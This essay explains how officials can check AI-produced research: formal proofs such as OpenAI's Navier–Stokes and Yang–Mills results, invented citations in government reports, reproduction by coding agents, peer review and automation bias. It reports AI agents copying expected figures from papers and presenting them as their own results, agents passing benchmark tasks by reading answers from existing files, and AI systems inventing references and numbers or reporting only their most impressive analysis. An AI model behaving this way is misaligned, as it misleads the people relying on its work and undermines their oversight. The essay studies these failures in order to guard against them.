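Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an operator N and what happens when one undoes it. Undoing N can make a function F rougher, so the proof needs a limit on how rough the result can get. The limit depends on the derivatives of F, which measure how fast F changes, how fast that rate of change itself changes, and so on:

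- Paper: size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives
- Lean: size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms in the Lean proof shrink faster than those in the paper, and this faster shrinkage requires the extra derivative.

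The paper and the Lean proof differ more in another part, which bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes from place to place, and the two arguments use different inequalities. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it took about three minutes to describe each mismatch. They say checking for such mismatches by hand is delicate and very time-consuming, and they expect there are more.

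None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean accepted the whole proof using only the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But nobody has checked the paper's own argument by computer. In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the theorem would probably count as "proof changed" and Lemma 8.6 as "statement changed". A mathematician can safely cite the theorem, but one who uses the four-derivative estimate in other work is relying on a written argument that still needs ordinary refereeing.

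According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. This is quite plausible, since one system found the solution and another wrote the Lean version. But OpenAI's explanation concedes the criticism, because readers had naturally taken the Lean code as a check on the paper.

### Why no program can translate everything faithfully

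Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their argument relies on objects that a text assumes to exist. For example, let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. Lean still accepts a proof of a careless translation, because Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1.

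The trap is easy to see here, but one can write an endless list of more complicated equations and ask of each whether such an n exists. No program can answer correctly for all of them, even if it could solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. So no program can translate every text in which n exists and decline every text in which it doesn't. A translator could avoid mistakes by declining all doubtful texts, but it would also decline some that have a faithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues describe building a translator that can be trusted in this way as a major open problem.

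The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it concerns the worst case over an infinite list and doesn't show how often an ordinary research paper contains such a definition. Eigner and colleagues infer from it that a person must stay involved, but it gives no reason to think that a person could solve the hard cases either. A better reason for involving a person is that many ambiguities have no mathematical answer, such as whether someone who wrote "0.37" was rounding.

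In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta had checked the meaning of the translations mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who read the code. One of them examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and he could not find one without a fatal error. These remarks come from an online discussion, not a systematic count, but they concern wrong statements that Lean had accepted, and a wrong statement is worse than a changed argument.

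People caught these mistakes quickly because they knew the textbooks and could read the code. Catching mistakes will be harder in longer proofs, such as Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Proving that the theory is mathematically well defined is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory contains no massless particles.

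On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's models produced a written proof that the theory exists, and on 16 October they finished the Lean version, according to a company statement quoted by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but did not publish the proof. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

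In a 3 November progress statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statement in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one. They did not need to check the logical steps, since the computer had done so.

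On 10 November they said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. They withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

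A simpler case shows how an existence theorem can be too weak. Suppose someone claims to have constructed the exponential function, and offers a formal proof that there is a function f with f(0) = 1. The proof is valid, but the function that equals 1 everywhere also satisfies the theorem. Requiring f to be its own derivative as well would leave only the exponential function. A specialist can see that this condition is missing from the theorem's statement without reading the proof.

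The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to the article in Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

Woit disputes that the result counts as half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he points to a passage in the official description that excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap. He thinks OpenAI's proof is of this kind. The committee disagrees, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the description with Witten. That makes Woit's reading less likely, though it does not address the passage he cites. The dispute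 is over whether OpenAI proved the statement in the official description, and neither side's position depends on Lean having accepted an invalid step.

### The dispute over withholding the proof

The committee's decision to hold back the material was controversial. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on how to release results called for immediate publication. The committee replied in the fourth statement that checking before release had been worthwhile because it had found the weak theorem and the missing credit. It compared the delay to the few days that arXiv, the main server for physics papers, holds submissions for its moderators to check. But it accepted that a group should not set the rules for its own delays, and released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

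In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit replies that keeping the proof secret for a month left experts unable to challenge OpenAI's announcement. He seems to be right. ArXiv's moderators hold back a paper before anyone has heard of it, but OpenAI had already told the press about its result. The committee's delay would have been much easier to defend if OpenAI had kept quiet that month.

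Woit also reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive written explanations from it, work that the committee had kept for itself.

### What outsiders could certify

After 15 days, five physicists who had not written the proof, and did not fully understand it, could confirm that the formal definitions were the usual ones and that the object satisfied conditions which only the right theory should meet. They could also confirm which earlier work the construction relied on. They relied on the computer to check the logic. They could not vouch for the written argument in the same way, or explain why the theorem is true.

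This division of labour might suit a regulator or a board. A committee could never check a million lines of code, but it may be able to read the main theorem and the definitions it depends on. A decision-maker can then ask the committee's members what the theorem means in plain words, what else would satisfy it, and what extra condition they tried to add. The answer to the second question was "a bit too weak", which OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned.

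But the committee members were leading specialists in the theory. Someone who knew only Lean could have confirmed that the code compiled without noticing that the theorem was too weak. A formal proof therefore reduces how much experts have to read, but the decision-maker still needs them.

### Hundreds of results at once

A committee of five cannot do this for everything. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the original count as 722 and says OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems.

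The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. That left 719, in 372 families of related results. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing the proof in some and clarifying its conditions in others.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. For these, the remaining questions are whether the formal statement matches the advertised one, and whether the result is new and interesting. For the other 58%, readers also have to ask whether the reasoning is correct, and OpenAI warns that some of these results could have issues. The headline figure of 719 doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so anyone who wants to rely on a manuscript should first check whether its main result has a Lean proof.

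When there are too many claims for people to check them all, Eigner and colleagues suggest starting with those that are ambiguously worded, those on which tools give conflicting results, and those whose formal version translates back imperfectly. Claims that several different kinds of tool have proved need less attention. However, these signs would not reveal an error that every tool makes in the same way, so it is worth reading a random sample of the rest.

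### Proofs about software

Officials are more likely to meet formal proofs in software than in pure mathematics. For example, a supplier might offer a hospital a program with a machine-checked proof that one of the program's libraries (packages of ready-made code) is secure.

Software suits formal proof because a program is already a formal object, so nobody has to translate it from prose. A proof can also cover every possible input, whereas testing can try only some. But the property being proved still has to express what people care about. Suppose a proof shows that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that the program using it does one thing at a time. That proof does not cover larger inputs, errors that arise when several processes interact, stolen passwords, or a program that calculates the wrong dose without crashing.

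The hospital's board might hear that the library is "mathematically proven secure". The proof would support a narrower claim that specifies the type of error, the size of the input and the kind of program. The board should ask for that claim in writing. It is still very valuable, because the proof would rule out a whole class of crashes that testers might have missed.

### What a formal proof cannot cover

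Most research has no theorem to prove. Eigner and colleagues say that tools cover identities and inequalities well, but most results in statistics and simulation only partly, because numerical evidence supports those results but doesn't prove them. No formal tool covers claims about the world that need testing against data.

Even in theoretical physics, formal proof is mostly out of reach. Michael Douglas, a member of the Yang–Mills committee, writes that most results in the field are not theorems, and that physicists justify them by arguments they trust without rigorous proof. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) translates one famous result of this kind into Lean by treating some of the physical reasoning as axioms. Lean can then confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, and a sceptical physicist can see which axioms to dispute.

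One could do the same for part of the filter analysis. Suppose it assumes that filters prevent 40% of the infections that pupils catch in classrooms, and that pupils catch 60% of their infections there. Filters would then prevent 24% of all infections, roughly the quarter the minister read about. Lean could certify this step, and such a certificate would be useful in a model with hundreds of steps. But the certificate would still be valid if pupils really caught only 30% of their infections in classrooms, in which case the filters would prevent only 12% of all infections.

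Most policy questions also involve value judgements. Given the figures, Lean can show that one plan costs less per infection avoided than another, but not how many days of schooling are worth the price of a filter, or whether a small benefit for every child is better than a large one for children with asthma. The minister could add her answers as axioms, but she would still have to choose them herself.

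The 40% and the 60% are different, because they are factual claims. The AI system may have taken them from a published study, calculated them from school records or made them up. The minister's staff will have to check the sources and the data to find out which.

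## Checking sources, data and code

Suppose the AI system took the 40% from a published study of air filters and calculated the 60% from the department's contact-tracing records. The minister's staff have six ways to check the resulting estimate of 24%. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive, with a rough guess at each one's cost here.

| Check | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
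|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sources exist? | Minutes per source | Invented references | Real sources that do not support the claim |
| Do they say what the analysis claims? | An hour or more per source | Misquotation, studies of the wrong people | Studies that are themselves wrong |
| Does the code run? | Hours | Missing files and software | Wrong calculations |
| Do the same data give the same answer? | Hours to days | Copying errors, invented results | Faults in the data or method |
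| Does another reasonable analysis agree? | Days to weeks | Conclusions that depend on one choice | Faults in the data that both analyses use |
| Do new data agree? | A winter | Flukes, and patterns peculiar to the old data | A flawed measure, if the new study uses it too |

Researchers usually use "reproduction" to mean rerunning the original code on the original data, and "replication" to mean repeating a study with new data. But fields use these words inconsistently, according to *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026).

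### Official documents with invented sources

To check that a source exists, somebody has to search for its title and open the link. Between May 2025 and April 2026, public bodies released at least five documents whose sources nobody had properly checked this way.

The US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited seven sources that did not exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. NOTUS reporters spent five days checking the report's 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They searched the journals' tables of contents and wrote to the listed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a paper on teenage anxiety, told them that neither she nor her colleagues had written it. The Washington Post also found a marker typical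 of ChatGPT in dozens of the footnotes, according to George's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026). The White House called the mistakes formatting errors and removed the seven references.

In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte charged the employment department A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a professor there with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and he alerted the press. Paoli (2025) adds in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

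In a letter the Australian government released as Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte said its consultants had used AI at the very end of their work to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The system introduced errors even though they had given it the full list of sources. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of them but missed others until a newspaper asked about four references. The firm refunded A$97,587, according to Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The employment department replaced the report in October 2025 and corrected it again in February 2026, as its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* shows.

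Deloitte had also written a 526-page health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. A local reporter asked some of the researchers named in its references about their papers. His article in The Independent, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*, reports that at least four sources did not exist or appeared not to. One of the researchers, Martha MacLeod, said her team had never done the cost-effectiveness analysis attributed to it and never had the financial data to do one. Deloitte admitted the errors but stood by its work. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reports that the province's accounting regulator later said it could not investigate because the contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, not its registered accounting firm.

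The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, made similar mistakes in two reports in autumn 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, clicked on the links and found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. One supposed Microsoft web address contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted the errors and said it had let AI make minor editorial revisions, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. The change log in the corrected October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), has only the words "References edited" for December and January, with no mention of invented sources.

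South Africa went furthest in response to invented sources by withdrawing its entire draft national AI policy. The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 after cabinet approved it. About two weeks later, News24 reported that several of the journals the draft cited were fictitious, according to ITWeb (2026). A civil rights group counted at least six invented sources among the 67, according to iAfrica. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy within days, as Reuters reported in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

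Outsiders found the errors in all five cases. A quick check of 20 references picked at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six invented sources in the South African policy, and a 67% chance of finding at least one of ENISA's 26 wrong footnotes. But it would have had only a 24% chance of finding any of the seven invented sources among the American report's 522 citations. Checking every reference is better. A program can do most of this, and a person can follow up the references it cannot find.

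American officials and Deloitte said that the substance of their reports was unaffected. This is plausible for the Australian report if, as Deloitte says, the AI system invented the references after the consultants had finished their analysis. It is harder to accept for parts of the Canadian plan, which cited invented papers as evidence that retention bonuses and local recruitment save money. The province's health department replied that the plan's lasting value lies in its forecasting model, which the false references did not affect. Even if that is right, the claims about cost are now unsupported. Likewise, if the filter study turned out not to exist, the minister would have no reason to believe the 40%, however good the contact-tracing records were.

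### Are invented sources a fading problem?

George cites a 2023 study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. In a 2025 study, the later GPT-4o fabricated about one in five citations, and did worse on obscure topics. The studies used different tests, so the similar rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not show that progress had stopped. All three models are long out of date. Current systems can search for sources instead of writing references from memory, which should reduce fabrication, but the old rates do not show by how much.

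The research that reaches a minister also depends on which AI model people use. Deloitte's letter names GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as the models behind its in-house tool in 2025. New cases keep appearing. In June 2026, GPTZero examined a report on AI agents by the consulting firm KPMG and found that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, and its count of errors includes garbled titles and wrong authors as well as invented works. A single report also can't show how common such errors are.

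It is therefore too early to say that the problem of invented sources is fading. The best systems probably invent far fewer than GPT-3.5 did, but if the rate fell to a tenth of its earlier level while departments published ten times as many AI-written references, readers would come across just as many false ones.

### Whether a real source supports the claim

NOTUS also found real studies that the American commission had misread. The commission cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but one of the reviewers told NOTUS that they had not looked at therapy. The commission also cited a study of college students in a passage about children's sleep. A program that only checks whether links work would have passed both references.

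Suppose the minister's staff find and read the filter study. It did measure infections in schools, but the AI system left out the range around its 40%, which ran from 15% to 60%. Combined with the 60% from the tracing records, that range means the filters would prevent between 9% and 36% of all infections. The minister should therefore be much less sure of "a quarter" than she was, even though the source is real and the AI system quoted it accurately.

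The cited study may also be unreliable. George notes that publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, largely because of companies that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Checking a quotation against such a paper will confirm the wording without revealing that the research is unsound.

Evidence reviews aim to summarise everything known about a question. A reader can check each study in a review but will not notice the ones that are missing. One way to test an AI system is to give it a question that experts have already reviewed, without access to their review. The department should then compare the studies that the system and the experts found, the figures they took from them and the conclusions they drew. A system that found 36 of the experts' 40 relevant studies would score 90%, but the four it missed might be the largest trials, and including them might reverse the conclusion. Experts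 miss studies too, so somebody has to look into the disagreements before counting them all as the system's errors.

### Running the code again

The script that calculated the 60% may fail on another computer because it looks for a folder that exists only on the original one. Once the staff have fixed the folder location, they can check whether the script prints 60%. If it prints 50%, somebody may have copied the number wrongly or changed the script afterwards, or the AI system may have made the number up.

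This work is slow by hand. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), one project needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. AI agents can now do much of it. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a published paper and must reproduce particular results. At the hardest level, the agent gets no instructions for running the code, and the best score in 2024 was 19%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a score of 100% on a corrected version with 39 tasks. They had found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks, and 20 tasks that an agent could pass by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They also ran a small randomised study with 20 papers, in which people helped by an agent reproduced the results in less than half the time.

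*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 54 papers with messier files. Apart from ten impossible tasks, it used only results that people had reproduced identically three times, so failures were due to the agent. Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 93% of the results, and every tested result in 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex reproduced 62% of the results, and every tested result in 36% of the papers, largely because it often could not repair broken file paths or install missing software. Both agents used models from early 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them.

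These scores depend on the original code and data being available and working. Rebuilding a result without the code is harder. Alizadeh and colleagues report that on PaperBench, an earlier test with machine-learning papers, the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%.

### Agents that know the expected answer

In the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents too little data or code to reproduce the result, and both agents always correctly said so. But when the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code was right only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other runs, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper and present it as their own result.

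The researchers then told the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code now recognised 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex 60%. The instruction seems to have lowered Codex's rate, whereas the paper alone had already lowered Claude Code's. These differences are rough because there were only ten tasks, each run three times.

Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a script that produces an effect of 0.12 where the published paper has 0.18. An agent trying to get 0.18 could leave out some people or adjust for different factors until it does. The minister's staff should therefore give an agent the tracing records and the script, withhold the 140-page analysis, and then compare the agent's numbers with those in the analysis.

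### Wrong results that reproduce perfectly

A trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, shows that a successful reproduction may reveal little about errors in a study's code. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the paper or the code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Each event used two studies whose chosen results the organisers had already been able to reproduce, even though they had found errors in the code.

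| | Without AI | With AI help | Led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the study's conclusions, such as merging two datasets wrongly. Teams with AI help reproduced the results about as often as teams without it, but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. The 37% figure is out of date, since the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer models may well be better at finding errors too. But the trial shows that people can reproduce a result without noticing what is wrong with it.

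A script with no coding errors can still mislead if the AI system ran many analyses and reported only the most impressive result. Suppose filters have no effect, and the system tries 20 analyses, each with a 5% chance of suggesting an effect by accident. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one suggests an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower, but a system that works for an hour can try far more than 20. Rerunning the reported script won't reveal the problem, because it will produce the same result. Ding and colleagues list this selective reporting among the ways an AI-written paper can mislead. The staff should ask how many analyses the system ran and see all the results.

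### Another reasonable analysis

They can also analyse the tracing records differently. Suppose the records cover 1,000 infected pupils, and tracers worked out that 300 caught the virus in classrooms and 200 elsewhere. The AI system ignored the other 500 and so calculated that 60% of infections happened in classrooms. If all 500 caught the virus elsewhere, the true share is 30%, and if they all caught it in classrooms, it is 80%. If filters prevent 40% of classroom infections, as in the study, they would prevent between 12% and 32% of all infections.

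Neither extreme is likely, but ignoring the missing cases is also a guess. Tracers may identify an infection in a classroom more easily than one on a bus, because they have a list of who was in the classroom. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* counts the treatment of missing values among the unstated choices that cause reproductions to fail, and here that choice matters more than any error in the code.

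AI makes such alternatives easy to produce, but somebody still has to decide which are reasonable. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that used AI tools to write empirical papers against a deadline. The tools produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Three analyses whose differences her staff can explain might help the minister more than 300 that nobody has read.

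### New data

Every analysis of the tracing records shares their faults. If the records come from an earlier virus that spread mainly among teenagers, they may be of little use for understanding one that spreads among six-year-olds. Reanalysing them will not reveal this problem, but new records from the current outbreak might.

New data can also expose a fluke, because a fluke is unlikely to happen twice. But replication is slow. *PaperRepro* mentions a psychology project that took over five years to repeat 100 studies. The minister's lottery, in which half the schools get filters first, would take one winter.

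Even the lottery could mislead her if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose it counts positive tests, and parents at schools with filters feel safer and test their children less often. Positive tests would fall at those schools even if the filters did nothing, and a second trial that counted positive tests would probably find the same. The department could catch this by testing a random sample of pupils at every school.

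## How well people review AI research, and why they defer to it

The minister could send the filter analysis to three epidemiologists and ask whether it is sound, instead of having her staff spend weeks on the data and code. Scientists judge most research this way, through peer review, in which specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it. But reviewers can miss serious mistakes, and even if they find one, the minister and her officials may follow the analysis anyway.

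### What reviewers miss

Researchers have tested peer review by planting mistakes in a paper and sending it to experienced reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes several such trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of about two of eight planted weaknesses. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 522 reviewers in a separate trial found an average of 2.6 of nine. Training the reviewers helped little, and reviewers of the same manuscript agreed only weakly.

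These trials used medical papers and are well over a decade old, but they give the minister a starting point. If each of her three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a particular mistake, and they work independently, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all of them miss it. The chance is higher if they tend to miss the same mistakes. Three epidemiologists may all know little about ventilation, so she would do better to replace one with a ventilation engineer. AI-written errors will probably also be harder to find than planted ones, because training on human ratings tends to remove the mistakes that people notice.

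Many mistakes survive peer review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that went through 2,500 published papers on AI and found an average of 4.66 mistakes in each, most often in formulas. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one that might be substantive. Some of these will be false alarms. Reviewers also miss invented references. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences had at least two references that were probably made up.

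### When the paper is AI-written

Human reviewers have also judged papers written entirely by an AI system. Yamada and colleagues submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a large AI conference, with the organisers' permission (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. One of the three averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does, and people had picked the three papers from a larger batch. Still, the reviewers scored this paper above many written by people, and they had no way of knowing whether its experiments were sound.

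That gap is serious because a well-written paper can be based on broken experiments. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that Beel and colleagues examined an AI research system in 2025 and found that five of its twelve experiments failed, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also describes an audit by Luo and colleagues of hidden faults in the methods of two AI systems. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would be right about half the time. With the files from the research, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The minister's epidemiologists would therefore learn much more from the system's logs, code and discarded analyses than from rereading the 140 pages.

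### Proofs that experts accept but learn little from

Even when experts are sure that a result is correct, they may not understand why. Two weeks after OpenAI released a 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, NPR asked mathematicians about it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). They accepted the proof as correct because the Lean version compiled. But James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

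Russell Impagliazzo had a similar reaction in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of computers that he helped propose. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he says that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution.

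Their disappointment matters outside mathematics because someone who knows why a result holds can often tell when it will stop holding. Suppose an epidemiologist has checked every number in the filter analysis but doesn't know which ones drive the conclusion. She can tell the minister that the estimate follows from the assumptions, but she would have to start again if the virus turned out to spread mainly at lunch. It is too early to say that AI proofs will stay opaque, since two weeks is a short time to study a paper of this length. For now, experts can confirm a result without understanding why it holds, so their confirmation can mean much less than it used to.

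### More papers than reviewers can read

Reviewers also have less time for each paper. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. According to the Russian news site The Insider, submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years.

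On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators still have to read them. A paper with many authors counts only against the person who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to get around the cap by having members take turns uploading.

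Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month is weak evidence of whether the cap works. The cap may also help moderators more than the total suggests. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

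Conferences, which do review papers for quality, face the same growth. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports that ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. STOC had about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list now shows 1,665 submissions to STOC, even though STOC limits each author to five.

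Naito describes the problem with a simple condition. Let V be the number of results that need review in a given period, L the hours one proper review takes, and C the reviewers' available hours. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

If a department's reviewers have 120 hours a month and each AI-produced analysis takes 12 hours to review, they can review ten. If 25 arrive, they must either leave 15 unreviewed or spend less than five hours on each. Evidence from patent offices suggests that the shorter reviews would be less reliable. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

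Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers absorbs 2.6 years of growth. Naito has not calibrated his theoretical model against any real institution, but the 2.6-year figure is simple arithmetic. He applies the model to institutions where anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A minister is better placed, because she can ask her department to commission fewer analyses.

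### Two ways of trusting a machine too much

Psychologists distinguish two errors that result from automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though better evidence is available. Officials make an omission error if they fail to ask about the 500 pupils whose infections nobody could trace because the analysis never mentions them. They make a commission error if they use the 60% figure for classrooms even though school nurses report that most pupils are catching the virus on buses.

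The classic experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments, which the researchers told them were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

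*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute this behaviour to how people allocate limited attention. People watch a machine less closely when it seems to be working well. That is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but a good record can make the next mistake harder to catch. The two errors also call for different precautions. Officials who see conflicting evidence may need encouragement to use it, but if they have no idea that anything is missing, somebody needs to check.

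### Experiments with officials and doctors

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about renewing teachers' contracts, using a prediction of each teacher's performance. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information gave reasons to doubt it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None of the experiments found that participants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

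This counts against the idea that officials defer to computers more than to human experts. It does not show that the civil servants were careful, because they could have deferred too much to both equally.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more cautious because of a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to administer childcare benefits. That is plausible but hard to test afterwards. A minister who has long wanted cleaner air in schools might ask herself how she would have treated the same 140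 pages if they had recommended against filters.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a national security task. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Because the participants were members of the public, soldiers or intelligence analysts might behave differently. But many senior officials probably belong to the middle group, having used a chatbot often enough to be impressed by it.

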